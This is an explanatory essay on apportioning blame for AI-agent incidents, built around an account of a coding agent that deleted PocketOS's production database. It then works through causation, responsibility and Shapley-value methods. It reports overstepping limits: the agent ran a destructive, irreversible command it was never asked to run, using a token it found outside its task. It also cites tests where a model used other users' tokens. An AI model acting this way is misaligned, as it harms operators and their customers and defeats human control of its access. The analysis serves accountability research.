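# Assigning Blame for Incidents That Involve People and AI Agents

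## One deleted database and four meanings of blame

When an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools) causes harm, several people and companies have usually contributed. Someone gave the agent a task and access, a company trained its model, and other companies built the software through which it acted. Assigning blame means working out how each of them, and the agent itself, is related to the harm. The methods for this come from philosophy, game theory, safety engineering, accident investigation and law, and most are older than AI agents.

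On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A production database is the live one, on which customers depend. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. (Some press reports misdate the deletion to that Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry has the right date.)

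The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. By Crane's account, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume.

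On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that on Sunday, once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

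At least six factors contributed to the harm. One was the operator, the person or firm that sets an agent to work, instructs it and gives it access. In this case the operator was Crane's company, which had left the token where the agent could read it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him that it also allowed deletions.

The standing instructions in Cursor, the coding tool, and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. But these were only text for the model to read, and no software enforced them. The rule reproduced in Crane's post is also about git, a program for managing versions of code, so its intent covered deleting a storage volume but its wording did not.

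Blame could also fall on the model, which made the choice, or on its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, disclosed that the model was at times "overly agentic" in coding work and took risky actions without first asking the user. The American Bazaar reports that in Anthropic's tests the model had found and used other users' access tokens. What happened at PocketOS two months later was uncomfortably similar.

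The last two links belong to the platform. Railway deleted the volume as soon as it received the command, although a customer who deleted the same volume through its dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The backups PocketOS relied on were stored in the volume they were meant to protect. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the loss as an insurer might, identifies the token and the backups as the two layers where no technical barrier protected production.

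### Where Crane and Railway disagree

The two sides agree on the command and on how the agent got the token, but they disagree on whether tokens with narrower permissions existed and whether the backups survived.

Crane wrote that customers could not restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave unlimited access. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that narrower tokens did exist, and that a token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project. The token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

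Railway's *Public API* documentation lists the same types, and a user of Railway's forum, pascal, was already working with project tokens well before the incident. So Crane was wrong about environments. He seems to have been right about operations, though. None of the tokens that a customer can create in the dashboard comes with a setting that permits changes to domains and forbids deletions. If the domains in question belonged to the live site, even the narrowest suitable token would have had to reach the production environment, and it might have deleted the volume just the same. (This is not certain, because pascal found that Railway's system rejected some requests from project tokens.)

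Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, and that 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab answered that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up their own. He explained that the agent's command had also triggered the deletion of the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

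Crane was right about everything a customer could see. Before the incident, Railway's *Backups* page included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and a customer, tlonny, had already raised the danger on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The offsite copies existed, but nobody reading that page could have planned a recovery around them.

After the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. Abdelwahab added that the deletion of backups now waits too, and promised to review how customers choose a token. In December 2026, the documentation still contained the warning about wiped volumes, and dashboard tokens still had no limit by type of operation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data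 came back (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

### Four questions inside one

Ask who is to blame for the PocketOS deletion and people will answer different questions without noticing. There are at least four:

1. What difference did each person, agent, tool or condition make to the outcome? This is causal contribution, and it carries no judgement of fault.
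2. Who deserves criticism or sanction, given what they knew and could have done? This is culpability.
3. Who has a legal duty to answer for the harm? This is liability, and it can exist without culpability.
4. What should change, so that the same thing does not happen again?

The answer to the causal question depends on which harm is meant. The agent's decision, the token and Railway's immediate deletion all helped destroy the volume. The backup arrangement played no part in that, but it greatly affected the weekend that followed, because Crane could have restored the recent backups on Friday evening if they had been stored somewhere else, where he could see them. Railway recovered everything, so there was no permanent data loss to explain.

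Judging the same parties by culpability gives a different result. The agent made the last decision in the chain, but it is not obvious what criticism or sanction would achieve against a program that will not remember them. Anthropic did not know about PocketOS, but it knew of the tendency and had published it, which counts partly for it and partly against it. Railway had built a delay into its dashboard, presumably because people delete things by mistake, but had left the delay out of the interface that programs use. Even so, it is hard to establish what Railway knew. When Crane first told Cooper what had happened, Cooper replied that it should not have been possible, whereas Abdelwahab said the interface had always executed deletions immediately. The operator's culpability is harder to judge, because Crane stored the token without knowing what it allowed.

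Liability can differ from both. PocketOS may have owed its customers a working service under its contracts, whatever the reason for the outage. If so, it could be liable to the car rental firms for what its supplier's system did on the command of another supplier's agent, and could then try to recover the money from one or both suppliers. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him admitting that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer" and comparing himself to a driver who had paid for airbags that turned out not to exist. The driver in this comparison admits helping to cause the crash but still wants the carmaker to answer for the injuries. That position is coherent, though a court might not accept it.

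The clearest case of two answers differing is Cooper's statement to ABC News, which Leib reports. Cooper blamed the event on a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, so by his account the fault was mostly the customer's. He then explained that Railway had patched its own interface. These two statements are consistent, because the best place to make a repair can be somewhere other than where the worst fault occurred. A 48-hour delay protects every Railway customer from every agent, while a reprimand to Crane would have protected one company from one token.

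In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compare the PocketOS case with two others. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes, and in February 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club together with its automated snapshots. In all three cases the operator's instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. This supports making repairs outside the agent. However, three cases are few, and the data was recovered in all of them. The sample may leave out incidents where no such layer existed and the data was lost.

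### Agents, trajectories and second runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a programmer puts the model inside a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as "run this command" or "read this file". The model outputs a request to use one of them in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or hits a limit.

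Kaya and colleagues built a very simple agent for their experiments. It has three tools, which run a database statement, list what the database contains and file a report, and it stops after 15 turns or ten minutes. The PocketOS agent had a wider reach because it could run commands on a developer's computer. A general tool for sending commands and a token were enough for it to delete Railway volumes, without a tool made for that purpose.

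A trajectory is the ordered record of what an agent, or a group of agents, saw, decided and did in one run. For PocketOS, it would include the task, the error message, each search through the files, the discovery of the token, the deletion command and Railway's response. Crane's post contains the command and the agent's later explanation, which Futurism noted is not wholly reliable, but leaves out the steps between the task and the command. Those steps matter because the agent could have gone wrong when it decided on deletion, when it looked for a token that nobody had given it, or when it failed to check what the volume held, and each mistake would need a different correction.

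Even a complete trajectory records only one run. Agents are non-deterministic, so the same agent can act differently the next time it is in the same situation. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the program usually picks among them partly by chance. A small early difference can then grow. When the agent meets the credential problem, it might ask the user about it on one run and start searching the disk on the next.

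In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by rebuilding reported incidents offline. They ran agents on each rebuilt incident and on a matching copy that lacked only the cause the report had blamed. Agents on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause present, and in at most 1% of runs without it. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agents wiped the production data in about half of runs.

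So in most runs the agent met the same hazard and did no harm. The outcome of one run, safe or disastrous, is therefore weak evidence of how likely the agent is to cause harm. The token at PocketOS would have been in the same file every time, but nobody can tell from that single event whether the agent would have deleted the volume one time in two or one time in a thousand.

### A small model of the incident

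The real case has too many links, and too few known numbers, for an exact comparison of methods. A much simpler one will serve. It is a simplification of the PocketOS incident with invented details, and it has three factors:

- A: the agent decides to delete.
- T1: an over-powerful token that the operator left behind is within the agent's reach.
- T2: a second over-powerful token, which the coding tool supplied, is also within reach.

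Harm occurs if the agent decides to delete and has at least one of the tokens:

Harm = A and (T1 or T2)

The second token is invented, as Crane's account mentions only one. The model also leaves out Anthropic, the missing delay and the backups, and it treats the agent's decision as a yes or no, although it might change from run to run. Each factor can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Three of them end in harm: A with T1 alone, A with T2 alone, and A with both.

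All three factors hold in the modelled incident. The agent decided to delete the database and had two tokens, either of which would have worked. The operator and the toolmaker can therefore each point to the other's token when asked who gave the agent the means.

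## Counterfactual tests and degrees of responsibility

A lawyer deciding the dispute over the two tokens would probably start with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The agent's decision, A, passes because the database would not have been deleted without it, even with both tokens available. Neither token passes, because if either T1 or T2 had been missing, the agent would have used the other. On this test, the agent's decision is the only one of the three factors that caused the deletion, although the agent could not have deleted the database without a token.

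Counterfactual tests can fail when causes are redundant. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest fire started by a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, either of which would have burned the forest down on its own, so removing just one would not have saved it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) makes the general point that if a party is responsible only for what it could have prevented, group decisions often leave nobody responsible. Someone could arrange this deliberately. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence on groups of AI agents, uses the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that stopping any one of them would have changed almost nothing.

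Pre-emption is a different problem for the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test, yet hardly anyone doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Similarly, if the agent found T1, deleted the volume and never opened the file that held T2, the toolmaker would have a decent case that its token, like Billy's rock, could have been used to delete the volume but played no part in the deletion.

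### Freezing part of the story

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair that starts from a structural causal model. In such a model, background variables represent what the modeller takes as given, and every other variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. To ask "what if?", the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on that variable. In the small model of the incident, the background makes A, T1 and T2 all true, and the equation Harm = A and (T1 or T2) determines whether harm occurs.

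Halpern and Pearl used these models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event (this fire, this deletion) as opposed to a general truth such as "smoking causes cancer". They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is the simplest. A factor, or a set of factors, X is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions, which he labels AC1 to AC3:

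1. X and the harm both actually happened.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if they keep the values they actually had and X changes, the harm no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC1 is obvious. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. For example, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition. It extends the but-for test by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If the investigator holds nothing fixed, AC2 is the same as the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

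This helps with Suzy once the model has two more variables, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and a rule that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In fact, Billy's rock did not hit. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when his throw is removed, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed.

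The earlier versions also let the investigator set other variables to values they never had, and needed extra conditions to limit this. In one counterexample, a prisoner dies because C loads and fires a gun. A had loaded a gun for B, but B never fired. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death because the investigator could imagine a situation in which B fires and C does not. Under the modified definition, other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values, so A's loading is not a cause.

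Changing token T1 alone never prevents the harm, whichever other variables are held fixed, but changing T1 and T2 together does. So the pair is a cause, and each token is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". He thinks that parts of causes are often what people ordinarily mean by causes. That seems right here, and it makes the operator and the toolmaker relevant again.

In Halpern's last example, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the companies are a cause only as a pair, like the tokens. If it takes 80, the modified definition makes the larger polluter the only cause, while under the older definitions the smaller one's status depends on whether the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount instead. Halpern does not claim to know the right answer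 for 80 kilograms, but suggests thinking in terms of degrees of responsibility.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supplied them. Take a factor and count the fewest other factors that one would have to change before it became a but-for cause. Call that number k. The factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

and anything that is not a cause at all has degree 0.

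Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree is 1/501.

In the small model, A is a but-for cause with no changes, so its degree of responsibility is 1. T1 becomes a but-for cause once T2 is absent, which takes one change, so its degree is 1/2. T2's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning with T1 absent.

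| Factor | But-for cause? | Actual cause (2015 definition)? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the agent's decision | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| T1, the operator's token | No | Part of one, with T2 | 1/2 |
| T2, the toolmaker's token | No | Part of one, with T1 | 1/2 |

These numbers add up to 2 rather than 1 because they are not shares of a whole, so an insurer cannot use them to split a bill. (Shapley values, the subject of the next section, do add up to the whole.) It is better to read them as distances, counted in the changes needed to prevent the harm. A's degree of 1 means that changing the agent's decision alone would have prevented the harm. T1's degree of 1/2 means that removing T1 would have prevented it only in combination with one other change. Chockler and Halpern use the measure this way in engineering, where a component's high degree of responsibility for an outcome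 means the system cannot tolerate that component's failure.

The degree of responsibility works less well as a measure of fault. If a third firm had left a third token within reach, the operator's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the operator had been no more careful. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law has a contrary principle, under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

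Researchers also disagree about whether the formula works with the modified definition. Sardianos and colleagues think it does not, because k counts variables set to values they never had, and the modified definition allows none. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for auditing incidents among AI agents, instead divide 1 by the number of factors in the joint cause plus the number that must stay frozen. For the tokens this is 1/(2 + 0), or 1/2 again, and A keeps its 1. The two formulas give different results in cases of pre-emption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy degree 1 in the fuller model, since they don't count holding Billy's miss fixed as a change. Du and Chen's formula, taken alone, gives her 1/2, because it counts the frozen miss. A report that quotes a degree of responsibility should therefore state which formula it used.

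### What the party believed, and what it could have done instead

Neither the counterfactual tests nor the degree of responsibility depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but it would be strange to think worse of him than of them.

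A party's degree of blame is its expected responsibility. This is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability it gave each situation. If each of the ten marksmen thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Now suppose that the operator, before starting the agent, gave a 20% chance that T1 could delete the production database. Hold everything else fixed, so that the operator expects the agent to decide on deletion and knows that T2 works. If T1 is powerful enough, leaving it in reach has degree of responsibility 1/2. If it is not, the degree is 0. The operator's degree of blame is therefore

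0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1

An operator who knew nothing of T2 would get 0.2, because T1 would then have looked like the only way in.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug the doctor prescribed without knowing it was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero relative to the doctor's own beliefs, but high relative to what a doctor who had read the literature would have believed. Crane's position is somewhat similar. If he had no warning of what his token could do, his blame relative to his own beliefs is close to zero, but a customer who had studied Railway's documentation would have had reason to worry. Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories have used the party's actual beliefs, the beliefs it should have had, and even its beliefs after the event.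 The formula works with any of these but doesn't determine which to use.

They also left out, on purpose, the party's intentions and what else it could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, took these up. They treat intention separately: roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Their measure of blameworthiness compares what the party did with an alternative:

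blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more probable the harm was under the action taken than under the alternative, or zero if it was no more probable. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the party than the action taken. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The party's blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

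The cost term is there because of cases like Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's doing nothing made Tom's death certain when he could have prevented it, so δ is 1, and still few people would blame him. For a less dramatic case, take the operator who does not know about T2 and gives T1 a 20% chance of being dangerous. Removing it would have lowered the chance of harm from 20% to zero, so δ is 0.2. If moving the token somewhere safe costs 1 on a scale where N is 10, blameworthiness is 0.2 × 9/10, or 0.18. If the only alternative had been to do without the agent altogether, at a cost of 8, it would be 0.04. (These costs are invented.)

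But if the operator knows about T2, it expects the harm whether or not T1 is there. Removing T1 would then make no difference, so δ is zero and so is blameworthiness. An operator who learns of somebody else's leak therefore becomes blameless for not fixing its own, which is the same failure the but-for test has. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator's blame would still be 0.1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with a group of fishermen. Each justifiably believes that the others will overfish, so each has little blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stock, possibly much less than an equal share. As a group, however, they could have prevented the collapse, so their collective blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this collective blameworthiness among individuals, but suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures may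 help. For redundant failures, it is therefore safer to report degree of responsibility alongside blameworthiness.

### When agents react to one another

Unlike tokens, agents watch what happens and adjust, so it is much less clear what an investigator may hold fixed. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) worked on this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The process in their title is a standard mathematical description of several agents that act in rounds, each seeing only part of the situation, with some chance involved. They turned it into a structural causal model by treating the chance as background variables, so that an investigator can replay a trajectory with the same chance outcomes and one action changed. They also used a variable for each agent's information state, which is the information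 the agent had when it chose.

In one example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, and always takes the second if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first, and the victim dies. Removing the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second opportunity. The but-for cause therefore has to include his not poisoning the water the second time, which is absurd. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second non-poisoning fixed, which makes the first poisoning the cause.

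In the second case, a bodyguard who suspects an attack can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches him and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the assassin's choice of wine stays fixed and the antidote is moved to the wine, the victim lives. The modified definition therefore counts the bodyguard as a cause of the death, even though he could not have prevented it, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

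Under their definition, an investigator finds a smallest set of actions whose joint change would have prevented the outcome, then splits it. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it with those changes in place; otherwise, it is only a circumstance. This correctly identifies the first poisoning as the cause in one case and the assassin alone as the cause in the other.

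They also changed the measure of responsibility. For the first poisoning, a version of Chockler and Halpern's rule gives the assassin degree 1 if he would have stopped after one attempt, but 1/2 if he would have tried again, because a second action of his would then have to change too. Under the new rule, an agent's own further misdeeds don't reduce its responsibility, so he gets 1 in both cases. An agent that would have kept looking for tokens if the first had failed is a similar case, and it would be perverse to count its persistence in its favour.

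To find out how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two partners followed fixed rules against two opponents who played partly at random. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the team analysed 50 games that the partners failed to win. With six cards, the partners made a total of 12 decisions per game. In at least half of those games, the but-for test counted three or more decisions as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition did the same for two or more. Correcting these errors and removing unnecessary parts from causes changed the partners' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the measure.

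Those percentages are the largest changes the three authors found, and they reported them to show how unfair an assignment could be. They also counted as an "error" any breach of conditions they had proposed themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of definition matters in practice, but it cannot show which definition is right. The choice also mattered in a five-card game that ended 0–0. Their definition yielded 19 combinations of cause and circumstances that would have turned the draw into a win, and most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other as the measure included more of those combinations.

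They also had advantages that no investigator of a real incident has. They knew every shuffle and both partners' rules, and their program could search all the alternative combinations of up to four actions. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single factor is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently. For a commercial agent, there is usually no record of the randomness in its choices.

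### Who draws the model

Suppose everyone agrees on the definition. The two sides can still get different answers by drawing different models of the same facts. Let the toolmaker's lawyer add a variable B, "T2 is in reach and T1 is not", and rewrite the rule as

Harm = A and (T1 or B)

This model predicts harm in the same cases as before. Both tokens were in reach, so B was false. If we hold B at false and remove T1, the harm disappears. T1 is now a cause by itself, and T2 is not part of any cause. The operator's lawyer can draw a similar model that reverses the roles of T1 and T2.

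Halpern makes the same construction with the lightning and the match, and regards it as an advantage. Adding the variable, he argues, shows that the modeller cares how the fire came about. This defence is fair when the record supports the variable, for example if the log shows that the deletion command carried T1 and the agent never touched T2, but poor if the only reason for adding B is whom it clears. Halpern acknowledges this risk in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), which describes the choice of variables as a powerful tool that can be abused. In *Causes and Explanations*, he and Pearl had already accepted that the choice is subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose, though they saw this as a reason for careful modelling and not as a defect.

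Anyone applying the test must also choose what counts as normal. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed that an imagined situation can show that something was a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what really happened. For T1, the imagined situation includes a project with no powerful token in its files. If "normal" means what developers usually do, and they usually leave tokens in files, that situation may be less normal than what happened, and the token would then not count as a cause. If "normal" means what security rules require, the token still counts as a cause.

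Omissions make the problem worse because we can always list more of them. Railway did not delay the deletion, Cursor did not block the command, PocketOS did not keep a visible backup elsewhere, and nobody happened to be watching the screen. Each of these absences made a difference to some part of the harm. Philosophers disagree about whether absences are causes at all. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny it, David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept it, and others give absences a secondary status. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) shows that the Halpern–Pearl framework can reproduce each of these positions by changing what counts as normal, so the framework gives no grounds for choosing between them.

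An investigator can at least state the norms explicitly. In Du and Chen's system, an omission counts only if somebody had registered a duty to act. The system reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so a party can be in breach without having made a difference, and the reverse is also possible. Du and Chen tested it on groups of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, where several solvers propose answers and an aggregator combines them. When the aggregator had a declared duty, it and a solver were joint causes of 138 of 145 failures, so blaming a single agent would have missed a cause in nearly every case.

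In another of their tests, a simulated machine starts up and strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody first issued the required halt. Their system blamed only the missing halt in all 74 incidents, while a method that removes one recorded action at a time always blamed the machine's command, which was not at fault. Du and Chen worked out the correct answers from the same theory of causation and duty that their program uses, so the perfect score shows only that the program applies the theory correctly. More tellingly, changing only the standard of duty, with the causal facts fixed, reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that any verdict must be accompanied by the standard used to reach it. Who wrote the register of duties arguably matters too. Railway's missing delay would count against it only if someone had registered a duty to provide one, and a platform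 is unlikely to register such a duty for itself.

The remaining reply is to have modellers justify their choices in public, preferably before anything goes wrong. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) calls for stated principles on what makes a model reasonable. Sardianos and colleagues propose that the deployer of a group of agents seal and publish a profile in advance, listing which channels it records, which it knows it cannot record, and what it will keep for a later replay. The profile is a commitment about evidence, not yet a causal model, and they have not built the design. It would still make it harder to tailor an account of an incident afterwards. They do not expect it to yield verdicts that people will simply accept, and they cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and co-authors in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched human judgements. A published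 profile also cannot list a hazard that nobody has noticed, such as the reach of Crane's token.

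## Shapley values and shares of blame

Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values add up to the total, so an insurer could use them to divide a bill. They come from cooperative game theory, where a game has a set of players, N, and a value function, v, that assigns a number to every possible group of players. In a joint business, the number might be the profit the group could earn without the others. For an incident, the players are factors, and the number is the harm that would have occurred if only the factors in that group had been present.

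The players in the small model are A, T1 and T2. ("Player" is only the mathematical term, since a token makes no choices.) The value function is 1 for any group that contains A and at least one token, and 0 for every other group.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total, v(N), among the players. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the harm it adds to that of the players already present, averaged over all possible joining orders. These orders are hypothetical and don't depend on when the operator created its token or when the agent found it.

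| Order of joining | Factor that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, T1, T2 | T1 |
| A, T2, T1 | T2 |
| T1, A, T2 | A |
| T1, T2, A | A |
| T2, A, T1 | A |
| T2, T1, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each token completes it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6.

The general formula for player i among n players is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

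where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the difference i makes by joining S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For T1, the only group that matters is {A}, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

Shapley's value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total: Σ φᵢ = v(N).
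- **Symmetry.** Two players that make the same difference to every group get the same share: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- **Null player.** A player that never makes a difference gets nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Additivity.** Dividing two harms separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing them together: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

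The small model shows why these conditions leave only one answer. Its value function is a combination of three simpler ones:

v = [A and T1] + [A and T2] − [A and T1 and T2]

Each bracket is 1 if everything in it is present and 0 otherwise. When all three factors are present, the first two brackets count the harm twice, so we subtract the third. The factors in a bracket are interchangeable and other factors don't affect its value, so the first three axioms require an equal split among the factors in the bracket. Additivity then gives A a share of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and T1 a share of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

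### Why the shares differ from degrees of responsibility

The degrees of responsibility in the same model were 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A degree depends only on the fewest changes that would make a factor decisive. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that it does not reflect how many sets of changes would do so. The Shapley value takes all of these sets into account. T1 makes a difference to only one of the four groups it could join (counting the empty one), while A makes a difference to three.

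The Shapley value still avoids the but-for test's mistake with redundant causes. *MeClear* (2026), a method for clearing harmful entries from an agent's memory, uses it for this reason. When either of two entries is enough to spoil the agent's work, each entry's Shapley value is half the damage.

But like degrees of responsibility, the shares depend on other people's mistakes. Adding a third firm's token would raise the agent's share to 3/4 and cut each token's share to 1/12.

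### Which properties should a method have?

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with other methods of assigning blame to agents that work as a team over many steps. They measure harm as the team's shortfall, which is the expected reward from the best joint behaviour minus the expected reward from the actual behaviour. A group's value is the part of the shortfall it could have removed by improving while everyone else acted as before. Adding an agent to a group therefore means correcting its behaviour rather than introducing its failing, but the Shapley value is the same either way, so the small model still gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

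One alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf index, which averages the same differences but gives every group equal weight. Another is average participation, the three authors' own method. For each group, it takes the shortfall the group could have removed and splits it equally among those of its members who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all groups.

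| Requirement | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the shortfall | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Rationality: no group gets more blame than the shortfall it could have removed | No | No | No |
| Symmetry: equal contributions, equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance: no contribution, no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
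| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on the differences an agent makes, and never falls when they grow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that helps the team | No | No | Weaker version |

In the small model, the Banzhaf index assigns 3/4 of the harm to A and 1/4 to each token. It over-blames, because these shares add up to 5/4. Average participation assigns 1/3 to A and 4/21 to each token, which leaves 2/7 of the harm unassigned.

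The last row of the table matters most if the blame is meant to change behaviour. In an invented example, a coding agent works with a reviewing agent that can check every command. A careful coder scores 10 without checks and 6 with them, because checking is slow. A careless coder scores 3 without checks and 5 with them. The coder in this example is careless, so the reviewer should check.

With two players, the reviewer's Shapley blame is the average of two losses: how much its choice lowers the team's score with the actual coder, and how much it would lower the score if the coder did as well as possible. The actual coder is careless, so checking loses no points, but it would lose 4 with a careful coder. The reviewer's blame for checking is therefore 2. Its blame for not checking is 1, because that loses 2 points with the careless coder and would lose none with a careful one. Checking is the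 right choice here and raises the team's score from 3 to 5, but it also doubles the reviewer's blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. One agent moved a piece across a grid where some squares carried penalties, and a second agent could override its moves by taking a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and the researchers varied the accuracy of that model. Under average participation, the second agent got the least blame when its model was accurate, as it should. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could have got less blame with an inaccurate model.

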